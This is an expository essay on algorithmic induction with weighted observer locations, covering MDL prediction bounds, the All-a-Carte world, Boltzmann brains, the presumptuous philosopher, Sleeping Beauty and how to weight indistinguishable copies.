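Averaging over every world and location takes a lot of computation, so practical learners often use the single hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the data. Both the minimum description length (MDL) principle and Hutter's rule for pairs of programs select hypotheses this way. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, distinguish two ways to predict with MDL. A static predictor finds the best hypothesis for the data so far and uses its forecast. A dynamic predictor finds the best hypothesis for the data followed by a 0 and the best for the data followed by a 1, and compares their scores. The static version needs only one search. Poland and Hutter regard much of machine learning as an approximation to it, since training a neural network with a complexity penalty produces one model that makes all the predictions.

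Both versions converge to the true probabilities if the true hypothesis has positive weight, but the guarantees are exponentially weaker than for averaging. The expected total squared error is at most

- ln 1/w for a Bayes mixture;
- 1/w + ln 1/w for dynamic MDL with its probabilities rescaled to sum to 1;
- 21/w for static MDL.

For an agent at place 101 of a known world with inverse-square weights, 1/w is about 16,800 and ln 1/w is 9.7. These bounds use squared error because static MDL's log loss can be infinite, as it is in the thousand-zeros world.

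The table of 1,000 rows shows that dynamic MDL can actually make much larger errors than the Bayes mixture, so its weaker guarantee is not just an artifact of the proof. With equal weights, one surviving row predicts a 0 and others predict a 1, all with the same score. Dynamic MDL therefore gives each outcome probability 1/2 for 999 steps, although the next observation is always a 1, and its total squared error is 499.5. The Bayes mixture counts how many rows predict each outcome, and its total is only 1.29.

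The factor 1/w limits how many hypotheses can have at least as much weight as the true one, because the weights sum to at most 1 and so at most 1/w hypotheses can have a weight of w or more. For decreasing location weights in a known deterministic world, only n − 1 places have more weight than place n, and the agent makes fewer than n mistakes even where 1/π(n) is much larger. For example, 1/π(n) is about 1.6n² with an inverse-square law and 2^n with geometric weights and r = 1/2.

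An agent that follows a single hypothesis may also keep switching between hypotheses. Poland and Hutter construct two hypotheses whose forecasts become more and more alike while the ratio of their scores oscillates forever, so with suitable prior weights the agent never settles on one. In a deterministic world this can't happen if ties always go to the earliest place, because the agent leaves a place only when an observation rules it out. It may settle on a place other than its own, but only if the observations at both places are exactly the same.

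Random observations can make the total error large even when the agent predicts well at almost every step. In *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2004), the hypotheses are coins. One is fair, and the others land heads with probability 1/2 + 1/4, 1/2 + 1/8, 1/2 + 1/16 and so on. If there are 2^20 equally weighted coins and the true coin is fair, the expected total squared error of static MDL is at least 12,483, while the mixture's is at most 14. But the error at step t is only of the order of 1/t for an enormous number of steps, so most of the total comes too late to matter to any realistic agent. In the table of rows, by contrast, the errors come immediately.

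For independent, identically distributed observations, the 2005 paper cites proofs that MDL's error always falls this quickly if the weights have "light tails", meaning that

Σ π(n)^s ≤ 1 for some s below 1.

Any power law with α above 1 can meet this condition if the agent scales its weights down. With α = 2 and s = 0.9, the scaling adds only 0.3 bits to every location's code length. Delta weights can't meet it however far the agent scales them down. Block k contains 2^k locations with weights of roughly 2^(−k)/k², so its contribution to the sum is about 2^(k(1−s))/k^(2s), which grows without limit as k increases. Omega, Rissanen's prior and complexity weights fail for the same reason.

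That sounds like a serious drawback of heavy tails, but the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and for coins an agent can do without it. Poland and Hutter prove that static MDL's expected squared error after t tosses is at most

(0.35 K + √(1.39 K ln t) + 6 ln t) / t,

where K is the code length of the true coin, whatever the weights of the others. If each location has its own coin and the agent is at place 1,000,000, the bound after 1,000 tosses is 0.068 with delta and 0.074 with gamma. Delta does slightly better despite its heavier tail, because it gives the true location a shorter code.

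## What happens when the world contains every possible observation?

Writing the positive integers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) and joining them end to end gives an infinite string that starts 11011100101. A very short program prints it, and it contains every finite string of bits. Hutter calls it the "All-a-Carte" world and presents it as a deliberately bogus theory of everything. The decimal version is Champernowne's number. If someone encoded the whole history of our universe as one long bit string, the All-a-Carte world would contain that string, along with every false history of the same length.

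A world that contains every possible observation can have a very short description, and no observation can rule it out. But the description alone doesn't predict the next observation, so any forecast the agent makes in this world comes from its location weights.

### The price of a perfect map

Take a record x of t bits. Putting a 1 in front of it gives a binary number with t + 1 digits, and the world prints that number in full. The numbers with t digits or fewer fill the first (t − 1) · 2^t + 1 places, so if v is the value of x read as a binary number, x occurs at place

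n(x) = (t − 1) · 2^t + 3 + v · (t + 1).

The formula gives place 10 for 01, although 01 also occurs earlier, at place 3. For a record of 1,000 bits, n(x) is about 2^1,010 or more. If weights never increase from one place to the next, specifying that place takes more bits than writing out the record itself. Hutter remarks that locating something in this world is equivalent to specifying it.

The record also occurs at infinitely many other places, and the agent must add up their weights. Hutter doesn't work out the total, but it takes only a few lines. Exactly one t-bit record starts at each place, so the 2^t possible records divide the whole weight among them. At most one in 1,024 of these records starts in the first 2^(t−10) places. The rest start only after that point and share the tail mass there, so on average each gets at most about 2^(−t) times that mass. This bound holds for any fixed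 string, however random it looks.

In the All-a-Carte world, every t-bit record has the same long-run frequency, 2^(−t). Typical records reach roughly that frequency once the numbers being printed have t digits, which happens around place t · 2^(t−1). If the weights are smooth, meaning that they change little between neighboring places, the total for a typical record is therefore about

2^(−t) × (tail mass beyond 2^t),

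give or take the factor of t/2 in the starting point. A world of fair coin tosses gives the same record probability 2^(−t) and needs no location. The All-a-Carte world therefore loses to it by log2 of 1 over the tail mass, which is about (α − 1)t bits for a power law and log2 t bits for delta. The table uses the more exact starting point, about 2^1,009 for t = 1,000.

| Weighting | Bits lost to the coin world after 1,000 observations | Odds for the coin world, from an even start |
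|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 2 | 1,010 | 2^1,010 to 1 |
| Elias gamma | 1,009 | 2^1,009 to 1 |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 101 | 2^101 to 1 |
| Elias delta | 10.0 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Elias omega | 4.5 | 23 to 1 |
| Rissanen | 2.8 | 7 to 1 |

With geometric weights and r = 1/2, the loss is more than 10^303 bits.

An agent with inverse-square weights loses about one extra bit per observation because it expects its own past to repeat. In the decimal version, the record 3712 occurs where 1237 meets 1238, and the next digits are 38. Consecutive numbers have nearly the same digits, so a record that straddles two of them is usually followed by its own beginning. In the binary world, a typical t-bit record first occurs where it straddles two t-digit numbers, and under an inverse-square law such places hold about half of the record's total weight. Unless the record has already started to repeat, the agent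 gives probability 3/4 to the next bit being the same as its first. With delta weights and 1,000 observations, that probability is only 0.501.

Smooth weights thus turn the All-a-Carte world into a slightly worse version of the coin world. An agent that considers only the All-a-Carte world never learns a pattern. A thousand zeros in a row get no more weight than a thousand typical coin tosses, so the agent has no good reason to expect another zero.

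### Putting the theory into the location

Complexity weights change this completely. The formula for n(x) is a short computation, so a program that prints x needs only a fixed addition to print the place where x occurs:

K(n(x)) ≤ K(x) + c.

A thousand zeros take at most 16 bits plus a constant, because a program can print them from the number 1,000. A patternless record of that length still takes about 1,000 bits. The agent now prefers places that continue its record simply, so its forecasts follow the pattern.

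Hutter's selection rule adds the lengths of the world program and the observer program. He concludes that this makes the All-a-Carte world the longest theory instead of the shortest, because the location contains the "gargantuan string" of the entire universe. That is true if the location is written out digit by digit. But if a short program prints the universe's history, a slightly longer one prints the location of that history. The rule counts program lengths, so the All-a-Carte world should be only a constant number of bits longer than an ordinary theory.

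How close does this agent come to Solomonoff's method? Let W(x) be the total complexity weight of all places where x occurs, and M(x) the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives to x. An algorithm can approximate W from below, so M dominates it, and the agent can beat Solomonoff's method by at most a constant number of bits. In the other direction, the single place n(x) already has weight at least 2^(−K(x)−c), and K(x) exceeds log2 1/M(x) by at most K(t) plus a constant. Together,

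log2 1/M(x) − c₁ ≤ log2 1/W(x) ≤ log2 1/M(x) + K(t) + c₂.

The term K(t) is the number of bits needed to specify where the record ends. Solomonoff's programs don't need to specify this, because they can keep printing past that point. For t = 1,000, K(t) is at most 16 bits plus a constant.

Counting more than one place gives a sharper bound. For each length k, divide the weight 2^(−K(k)) among the k-bit records in proportion to their probabilities under some computable distribution μ. Complexity weights dominate the result. Adding up all the records of length t or more that begin with x then gives

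log2 1/W(x) ≤ log2 1/μ(x) + K(μ) + log2 1/τ(t) + c,

where τ(t) is the total complexity weight of all integers from t onward. Solomonoff's method has the same bound without the τ term. The tail-mass penalty has therefore survived, but the tail now starts at t instead of 2^t and belongs to the complexity weights. The term grows without limit, though more slowly than any computable function that does so.

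The penalty never stops growing because no place in the All-a-Carte world follows a simple law forever. Every run of zeros ends, so an agent that keeps seeing zeros has to keep switching to hypotheses that locate it farther out. Its extra loss per observation still shrinks to zero, but Solomonoff's guarantee of a finite total error does not hold here.

A different layout of the world removes the problem. The output of Hutter's universal program forms a table with one row for each program it runs. If a location picks a row instead of a starting point, an agent can keep the same location for its whole life. Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, uses the corresponding fact that a mixture of all predictors that an algorithm can approximate from below, with weight 2^(−K(j)) on the j-th, is Solomonoff's prior for some universal machine. This mixture therefore has no τ term.

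In both worlds the world model stays fixed, and the agent learns only by updating its posterior over locations. Hutter's conference paper *Observer localization in multiverse theories* says in its abstract that including the observer's location is "necessary and sufficient" to keep a theory of everything from becoming a theory of nothing. The All-a-Carte world supports the claim that location is necessary. Whether it is sufficient depends on how locations are weighted. With smooth weights, the model of this world predicts coin tosses, but with complexity weights it predicts nearly as well as Solomonoff's method.

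### One program for everything

Leake takes this to its conclusion by proposing a single universal program as the only world hypothesis. This rules nothing out, because a different day, a different country, another branch of a quantum measurement and perhaps Middle-earth are all places in the same computation.

To support the idea that earlier or more compressible steps count for more, Leake points out that people mostly see coherent things on their screens, even though there are far more ways to fill a monitor with noise.

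Smooth weights can favor coherent observations in the universal program, but not in the All-a-Carte world, because the universal program reaches the output of short programs first. Suppose a 200-bit program produces an agent's observations from its millionth step onward, and the universal program gives it a fraction 2^(−200) of the running time. That step comes at about place 2^220 overall. Specifying the place takes about 235 bits with delta and 441 with an inverse-square law, however long the agent then goes on observing. A fixed routine also has to pick out that program's steps from all the others. With geometric weights and r = 1/2, specifying the place takes 2^220 bits. The preference for simple worlds must come from the order of the places or from their weights. The All-a-Carte world has no such order, so there the weights must supply the whole preference.

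It is still unclear what counts as an occurrence of the agent's observations. Leake imagines a chat partner who has just typed "I'm from", and asks whether the next word will be "California" or "Nuuk". "Nuuk" is shorter, so programs that print only "I'm from Nuuk" have more weight, but a chat partner is much more likely to come from California. Leake answers that programs which produce an observer reading "California" should have more weight than those which produce one reading "Nuuk". The agent therefore has to match its whole record, including everything it knows about people and places, not just the latest sentence.

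### Brains formed by chance

Hutter compares a world of endless random bits, which also contains every finite record, to an idea from physics. Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the observable universe might be a chance fluctuation in a much larger universe at maximum disorder. Arthur Eddington pointed out that smaller fluctuations are exponentially more likely (recounted in Jones and Müller, 2024, *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*). The smallest fluctuation that could account for someone's present thoughts is a single brain with false memories, which forms by chance and soon falls apart. Physicists call such brains Boltzmann brains, and some cosmological models predict vastly more of them than of ordinary observers.

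The tail-mass argument shows when brains formed by chance matter. Suppose that Bob's memories take up 8 million bits, that the ordinary Bob lives on a planet at place 2^1,000, and that chance fills the rest of a universe of N places. Chance produces any particular 8-million-bit record at no more than about one place in 2^8,000,000. With equal weights, Bob's own place has weight 1/N, while the brains that share his memories have a combined weight of up to about 2^(−8,000,000). Once N is much larger than 2^8,000,000, the brains can outweigh Bob's place. With delta weights, Bob's place has weight 2^(−1,019) however large N is, and the brains' combined weight is still at most about 2^(−8,000,000), even if the universe lasts longer and produces more of them.

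Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal, next to a library of all possible books of some greater length. The library contains *Hamlet* many times over, since any filler can follow the play. But "output the book on the pedestal" is a much shorter instruction than one that finds a particular copy in the library. Carlsmith mentions this as a hope some people have for complexity weights and says he has not thought about it much.

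The hope is justified, but the margin may be much smaller than the picture suggests. An instruction to output the first book in the stacks that begins with the text on the pedestal is longer than an instruction to output the pedestal's text only by a search routine. If the weights depend on complexity given the world, K(n|q), the library copies together have less weight than the pedestal by a constant factor. That factor could be large or modest, but it does not depend on the length of the play.

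Müller imagines a universe with one Bob on a planet and 10^90 brains that share his exact memories, and asks what Bob should expect to see next. Counting copies gives odds of 10^90 to 1 that he will see something chaotic. Müller instead compares programs that could extract Bob's experience from the universe. One follows Bob on his planet. A second scans the universe at random for any memories; it is short, but has almost no chance of printing Bob's. A third searches for Bob's memories in particular, so it must contain a complete description of them. Müller concludes that the first program outweighs the other two, and that the brains are irrelevant to what anyone will experience.

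The third program, however, can get its description from the first by following the ordinary Bob up to the present and copying his memories. It then looks for a fluctuation that matches them. This adds only a search routine of c bits and the present moment t, which takes K(t) bits, to the length of the first program. The odds in favor of an ordinary future are then about 2^(K(t)+c) to 1. For t = 8 million, K(t) is at most 31 bits plus a constant, and it is smaller if t is a round number. Adding more brains doesn't change these odds, so Müller's conclusion stands, but the advantage is far smaller than the factor of roughly 2^8,000,000 from smooth weights.

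Some cosmologists reject any model in which Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers. One argument is that in such a universe I would probably be a Boltzmann brain, and I am not. Another is that anyone who believed the model would have to distrust the memories and the physics that led to the belief. Jones and Müller point out that both arguments need the extra assumption that if M of an agent's N copies are Boltzmann brains, the agent should expect with probability M/N to see something chaotic soon. A physical theory can't supply this probability, because it describes all N copies but has no variable for which one is "me". The assumption also fails if there are infinitely many copies.

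Jones and Müller offer algorithmic probability as an alternative rule, without arguing that it is the right one. Under their rule, radiation from chaotic surroundings gets a low probability because it is unrelated to the agent's earlier observations and so compresses badly. The agent should therefore expect its observations to continue as before. How we judge the cosmological model thus depends on how we weight locations. In the calculation for Bob, too, equal weights and delta weights give opposite forecasts in the same universe. Looking at the sky doesn't settle the matter, because a universe full of brains also contains brains that falsely remember having looked.

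*Law without law* describes the problem as dissolved. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) claims only that an agent should not bet on a brain's future merely because brains are numerous, and calls it too strong to say the problem has been eliminated for cosmology as a whole. The second description seems better, because someone who insists on equal weights can still reach the old conclusion in any finite universe.

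McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate the algorithmic answer from opposite sides. The objection is that an observer's state includes more than the observer is aware of. An insect's nervous system may register the edge of a table just before the insect falls off. Similarly, a brain surrounded by hot chaos may already carry traces of it, which would make the brain's disintegration predictable. Leaving these traces out of the state seems ad hoc. The reply is that nearly all the brains with a given state are as disordered as that state allows, so the state carries almost no information about the surroundings.

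Location weights suggest another reply. If the agent can't access the traces of chaos, they are more unknown bits that it has to average over. Describing a place with a lifetime of orderly memories and hidden traces of chaos still requires specifying the same switch from order to chaos, which again takes about K(t) + c bits. If the agent can access the traces, it has a different record and should indeed expect chaos.

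A drawback of complexity weights is that if all of Bob's copies use them, nearly all will wrongly predict an ordinary next moment. Each brain has only a few observations left, though, so it can make only a few such errors.

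## How should weight be divided among places the agent cannot tell apart?

Suppose the million bits of a world from place 2 onward are the same as the million bits from place 2,000,000 onward. An agent with inverse-square weights starts with odds of 10^12 to 1 in favor of place 2. After a million observations the odds are unchanged, because Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor. Evidence can correct a badly chosen weight only if the two places yield different observations. If the two stretches later diverge, an agent at the distant place loses about 40 bits at that moment, regardless of how long it has lived.

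Until then, the division of weight between the two places has no effect on the agent's forecasts. Their total weight does matter, because it helps to determine which world the agent believes in. For a deterministic world q,

posterior of q ∝ w(q) · (total weight of the places in q that match the observations).

We call each matching place a copy of the agent. The agent has to decide how to divide weight among its copies within a world, and whether a world with more copies should get more total weight.

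### Self-sampling and self-indication

Anthropic reasoning offers two standard answers. Under the self-sampling assumption, the agent reasons as if it were drawn at random from the observers in its world. Bostrom's *Observation Selection Theory* applies this to "observer-moments", brief stretches of an observer's experience, and draws only from a chosen "reference class" of them. If the class has N members and m of them match the agent's observations, each member has weight 1/N and the world's factor is m/N.

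Under the self-indication assumption, one's existence is also evidence for a world with many observers. Every observer in every world then has the same weight, so the factor is proportional to m. Suppose one world contains only the agent, and another contains the agent and 999 people who see something else. Self-sampling over all observers favors the small world by 1,000 to 1, while self-indication favors neither.

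*Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* (Gunter, 2019) derives both self-sampling and self-indication from one formula. Each observer-moment gets a weight μ, and the probability of a hypothesis is proportional to the sum of (prior of the world) × μ over the matching moments in the worlds where it holds. Setting μ to 1/N gives self-sampling, and setting it to 1 gives self-indication. Location weights are another choice of μ, which must sum to at most 1 in each world. Self-indication can meet this condition only if the agent knows an upper limit on the number of observers. The agent can then give each observer a weight of 1 over that limit, and in smaller worlds some of the weight goes to unoccupied observer positions.

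Self-sampling requires a choice of reference class, and the class should include more than one's exact copies. *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (Dorr and Arntzenius, 2016) illustrates why with an example in which you and 20 friends have booked all 21 rooms of a hotel. You remember that either 20 of the rooms are red or only one is, and you consider both equally likely. You pick a room at random, and it is red. The odds should now be 20 to 1 in favor of the hotel with 20 red rooms, and a weight of 1/21 on each room gives that result. If you count only people in red rooms, the odds stay even, because everyone in the class sees red in either hotel.

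Bostrom proves more generally that if the reference class contains only indistinguishable observer-moments, no evidence can change the odds between two hypotheses that both guarantee at least one such moment. An agent makes the same mistake if it rescales its weights within each world to sum to 1 over the copies that still match its evidence. The All-a-Carte world contains every finite record, so every record would have probability 1 under that hypothesis, and its very short program would give it an advantage over nearly all rivals. The agent has to fix its weights before the evidence comes in, and places that don't match the evidence must then lose their weight.

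### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom argues against self-indication with a thought experiment in which physicists have narrowed their search to two theories, equally plausible on other grounds. Theory T1 implies a trillion trillion observers, and T2 implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are preparing an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because T2 is already a trillion times more likely.

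To compare weightings, suppose T1 contains one copy of the agent and T2 contains 10^12. If we number the copies and use the same weights in both worlds, the odds for T2 are

[π(1) + π(2) + … + π(10^12)] / π(1).

Equal weights give the philosopher odds of 10^12 to 1 in favor of T2. An experiment that favored T1 by a factor of 1,000 would still leave those odds at a billion to one, and bringing them back to even would take about 40 bits of evidence in total.

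On LessWrong, an online forum, one writer applied Solomonoff induction to the philosopher's case. The writer reasoned that specifying "I am person n" takes about log2 n bits, so copy n should have weight 1/n. The weights of a trillion copies then add up to about 28 times the weight of the first, so the odds for T2 are only 28 to 1. The writer was uneasy that multiplying both populations by the same number changes the answer. With 10 copies against 10^13, the odds are about 10 to 1, and with 10^12 against 10^24, they are 2 to 1.

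Commenters pointed out that extra copies can improve a theory's odds by at most a constant factor, because Solomonoff induction uses self-delimiting programs and so its weights, unlike 1/n, have a finite sum. For any weights that sum to at most 1, that factor is at most 1/π(1). With the gamma code, π(1) is 1/2, so the odds for T2 can't exceed 2 to 1, even if T2 has infinitely many copies.

Another commenter used an index of fixed length. If T2 has a trillion copies, about 40 bits identify any one of them, while T1 needs no index. Each of the trillion copies in T2 is then a trillion times less likely than the single copy in T1, so the odds are even. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 over the copies in each world gives the same result. If the agent used a 40-bit index in T1 as well, the copy there would have the same penalty as each copy in T2, and the odds would return to 10^12 to 1. Fixed-length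 indices therefore give self-sampling if the length depends on the number of copies in each world, and self-indication if the length is the same in every world.

Some people accept the philosopher's conclusion. *Solomonoff induction and sleeping beauty* argues for it with a story about Omega, an all-powerful being, who has just pressed a button that flipped a fair coin in a universe of 10^36 people. On heads, the button killed everyone except a trillion people chosen at random, and on tails it did nothing. A survivor should be nearly certain that the coin landed tails, and the post treats this as equivalent to Bostrom's case.

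The survivor's conclusion is right, but it doesn't depend on self-indication. The universe had 10^36 people before the coin flip either way, and each had only a 10^−24 chance of surviving if the coin landed heads. Bayes' rule therefore gives odds of 10^24 to 1 in favor of tails, however weight is divided among locations. Nobody in Bostrom's case has survived such an event, so the two cases match only if one makes the assumption behind self-indication, that T1 also began with a possible observer for every observer in T2.

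Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, defend counting with a different argument. They hold that an observer should make predictions as if chosen uniformly at random from all observers in the same "subjective state", meaning those who believe exactly the same things about themselves and their surroundings. If a theory allows several possible universes, each should count in proportion to how many such observers it contains. They argue that, if the theory is true, this rule maximizes the expected fraction of these observers who predict correctly. They avoid the hotel problem by defining the class before the next observation, when it still includes people who will see different outcomes.

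Their argument is most convincing when the number of copies depends on a chance event within one theory. If a coin toss creates either one copy or a trillion, and such tosses happen often, nearly all copies come from tosses that created a trillion. It is less clear what the argument implies for T1 and T2, since only one of them is true and there is no series of worlds in which to count successes.

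### Numbered rooms

Carlsmith's main objection to complexity weights is that they treat identical people unequally. He imagines a million people named Joe in white rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, all with the same experiences. His toy machine reads programs written with three symbols, two for binary digits and one to mark the end, so each extra digit divides a program's probability by 3. The number 1 has one binary digit and the number 10 has four, so under these weights each Joe should think he is 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10. Room 1,000,000 takes 20 digits, which makes it over a billion times less likely than room 1. Carlsmith calls this "soul magnetism", as if the Joes with short numbers attracted more souls.

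He turns the objection into a bet. Someone wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking, and cares only about the present one. The machine gives probability 3/4 to room 1. An offer of $30 in room 1 at the cost of $70 in room 2 then has an expected value of

3/4 · $30 − 1/4 · $70 = $5,

so both wakings accept, and together they lose $40.

Only equal weights rule out bets that lose money for the agent's copies as a group. Suppose an agent with two copies assigns probability p to being the first and 1 − p to being the second, with p greater than 1/2. It will accept a bet that pays the first copy $1 and costs the second any amount below p/(1 − p) dollars. If that amount is above $1, the copies lose money overall.

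Accuracy gives the same verdict. If each of N copies has to guess its own number, their average log loss is

(1/N) · Σ log2 1/π(n),

and this is smallest when all the weights are 1/N. For ten rooms the minimum is 3.3 bits. With the toy machine's weights, rescaled to sum to 1, the average is 4.2 bits.

Neither argument shows that an individual copy has made a mistake. The copy in room 1 wins its bet, and a copy that cares only about itself has no reason to maximize the group's total. Whether rationality requires equal weights anyway is disputed. *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) examines the philosopher Adam Elga's principle that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". A centered world, much like a joint hypothesis, is a world with a person and a time marked in it. The principle covers only copies within the same world. Elga considered it absurd to extend it to copies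 in different worlds, since one world can be far more plausible than another.

*Against Self-Location* (2024) takes the opposing view that no way of dividing credence among such copies is rationally compelling. The claim concerns uncertainty that remains even after the world has been fully described from the outside. For example, someone may know everything about two copies, including that one has blue hair and the other green, without knowing which one they are. No further fact about the world could then show that a credence of 1/2 in being the blue-haired copy is right and 3/4 is wrong.

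Weighting by complexity sometimes gives copies equal weight without a separate rule. Jones and Müller note that if two possible continuations of an agent's record are equally long and neither has any algorithmic relation to the record, algorithmic probability makes them about equally likely. This approximates Elga's principle for copies who are about to see different patternless strings, but a copy whose future is harder to describe still gets less weight.

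### Fairness against presumption

Supporters of complexity weights could reply that room numbers are a caricature. They could say that the shortest way to locate a person surely uses something else, and perhaps produces large differences in weight only among absurdly many copies. Carlsmith grants that nobody should expect room numbers to matter, but answers that the suggested alternatives are either caricatures too or too vague to assess. He also expects any real method to impose steep penalties, since telling many people apart takes many symbols and each extra symbol cuts the probability by two thirds. Finally, he argues that milder penalties bring back the presumptuous philosopher, because additional copies then add more to a theory's weight.

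An inequality makes this last point exact. If the weights never increase from copy 1 to copy N, their sum is at least N · π(N). Dividing by π(1) and rearranging gives

(odds for T2) × (π(1) / π(N)) ≥ N.

Suppose there are a trillion copies. To keep the odds for T2 no higher than 2 to 1, an agent must consider itself at least 500 billion times as likely to be the first copy as the last. If it instead never favors one copy over another by more than 1,000 to 1, it must favor T2 by at least a billion to one.

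| Weighting of the copies | Odds for T2 | Copy 1 against copy 10 | Copy 1 against copy 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, same weights in both worlds | 10^12 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/n | 28 | 10 | 10^12 |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 10 | 13 | 2 × 10^13 |
| Carlsmith's toy machine | 3 | 27 | 4 × 10^18 |
| Elias gamma | 2.0 | 64 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Elias delta | 1.9 | 128 | 6 × 10^14 |
| Equal, rescaled within each world | 1 | 1 | 1 |

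The inequality does not apply to the last row because its weights differ between the worlds. However, if the agent rescales over its copies alone, the evidence can never favor one world that contains a copy over another. If it rescales over a wider class, it has to decide who belongs to that class and know how large the class is in every world.

All the rows assume that the agent numbers its copies starting from 1. But a joint hypothesis weights places in the world, and the copies' places may be close together and far from the start. Suppose Carlsmith's ten rooms are at neighboring positions near 3 × 10^22. Delta gives all ten the same weight, and an inverse-square law gives them almost the same weight, so the bets that exploit soul magnetism disappear.

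The presumptuous philosopher problem then returns in full. If T1 has a single copy at that place and T2 has a trillion copies side by side from there onward, delta favors T2 by 10^12 to 1. The limit of 1/π(n) still holds, where n is now the place of the copy in T1, but for delta that limit is 2^87. If T2 is instead a larger universe with one copy in every 3 × 10^22 places, the odds are only about 26 to 1, because most of the additional copies are much farther out. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion similarly observed that, for hypotheses that specify coordinates, the density of the copies matters rather than their number.

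Among neighboring places without short descriptions, complexity weights are roughly even too, so they also reward a theory for packing in more copies.

### Sleeping Beauty

In the best-known puzzle about indistinguishable moments, Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and someone flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes once, on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of the first waking. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, which self-sampling also gives if only her own wakings count, and "thirders" answer 1/3, which self-indication also gives.

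Since Beauty's memory is wiped, we can treat each waking as a separate place where her record begins. If Monday is place m, the probability of heads is

π(m) / [2π(m) + π(m + 1)].

With gamma weights, the probability of heads on waking is 4/9 if Monday is place 1 and almost exactly 1/3 if Monday is far from the start. With geometric weights and r = 1/2, it is 2/5 wherever Monday falls. The halfer answer of 1/2 requires rescaling the weights after tails so that the two wakings together have the same weight as the single waking after heads.

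Halfers and thirders disagree about how complexity weights apply to the wakings in Sleeping Beauty. Halfers argue that "heads" is enough to identify a waking, while "tails" also requires the day. Each tails waking therefore takes one more bit to describe and is half as likely as the heads waking, which gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. *Solomonoff induction and sleeping beauty* replies that "Tuesday" is also enough to identify a waking, because it implies tails. The Monday waking after tails takes two bits, but it can be described in two ways, "tails, Monday" and "Monday, tails". Two two-bit descriptions together have the same weight as one one-bit description, so all three wakings have probability 1/3. The post expects the same to hold for the presumptuous philosopher but gives no proof.

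Taken literally, the thirder's four descriptions violate the Kraft inequality, since 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 is more than 1. Adding a bit at the front to indicate whether the coin result or the day comes next fixes this without changing the ratios. A harder problem is that "Tuesday" is a complete description only on a machine that can compute which coin result leads to a Tuesday waking. A machine that has to generate the world before it locates the observer needs the coin result first, so the halfer's count is right for that machine.

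Carlsmith gives examples that support different answers. If the machine finds people by room number, with room 0 occupied after heads and rooms 0 and 1 after tails, all three room numbers have one digit and the probability of heads is 1/3. If it draws at random from everyone in a reference class, the probability is 1/2. Complexities can't settle a question that depends on a one-bit difference, because they vary with the choice of universal machine.

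The writer who had proposed 1/n later attacked the halfer position in *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*. Omega flips a coin to decide whether to copy you. You give probability 1/2 to being uncopied and 1/4 to being each of the two copies. Omega will later shoot one particular copy, and the post's author assumes that the survivor then no longer needs the extra bit, so the odds between copied and uncopied return to even. Omega offers three deals, paid in chocolate bars:

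| Deal | Uncopied | Copy who survives | Copy who dies | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, after the copying | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 | +0.05 |
| Second, before the shooting | 0 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.125 |
| Third, after the shooting | −2 | +2.1 | none | +0.05 |
| Total | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 | |

You accept all three, and no version of you comes out ahead.

A commenter found the error in the third row. A Bayesian who is still alive rules out being the copy who died, which leaves weights of 1/2 and 1/4, or odds of 2 to 1 for being uncopied. The third deal then has an expected loss of 0.63 bars, so you refuse it. The trap works only on an agent that recalculates the length of its description whenever the world changes, not on one with fixed location weights. The two copies still lose more from the first deal than the uncopied version gains, so the complaint about group losses remains.

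### Does a thicker computer count double?

The number of copies isn't always clear. Christiano describes a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulation of a person and could be split into two working computers, each one atom thick. If the thick computer counts as one copy and the halves as two, then splitting it creates a person, and Christiano sees no good way to say when this happens. He prefers to count the thick computer double even before the split, because the simulation already has two equally complex descriptions, one pointing to each layer, and splitting the computer doesn't add any.

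Dai objected that this has strange consequences for choices. Suppose you live on the thick computer and must either move to a thin one or let a coin flip decide whether the simulation shuts down. Both options halve your expected weight, so you should be indifferent between them, but hardly anyone would be.

Another commenter questioned whether a location has to be a plain coordinate. Suppose the computer will lose one layer if a coin lands heads. If locations are coordinates, twice as many of them point to the person after tails, so the person should expect tails with odds of 2 to 1. But a location could be a short program that finds the computer at an early time and then follows it. Losing a layer hardly affects such a program, so the odds stay even. Only a real split divides the weight, because the program must then specify which half to follow. Carlsmith similarly objects that Christiano's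 answer assumes a method that samples atoms or points in space, which nobody has shown to be shorter than one that samples computers or causal structures.

Even if each layer is a separate place, the layers needn't have equal weight. Suppose a program first finds the computer and then specifies the layer in gamma code. The first layer takes 1 bit and the second takes 3, so the second has a quarter of the first's weight. Two layers together then have 1.25 times the weight of one, and a million layers have less than twice the weight. Two layers would have twice the weight of one only if all layers were weighted equally, but then a computer a trillion atoms thick would count as a trillion people.

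### Infinitely many copies

The best defense of unequal weights is that they are unavoidable in an infinite world. Equal weights on infinitely many copies violate countable additivity, as Pruss also points out for observers in an infinite universe. Carlsmith concedes that ordinary probabilities over infinitely many copies of Joe seem to require some form of soul magnetism. He adds that it would be arbitrary to treat copies equally in finite worlds and unequally in infinite ones, because one would have to know whether the world is infinite before comparing any two rooms.

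Gunter explains that self-indication also makes an observer certain that the world is infinite if an infinite world has any positive prior probability. Location weights avoid this problem. If one world has a million copies and another has infinitely many, gamma weights favor the infinite one by only about one part in a million.

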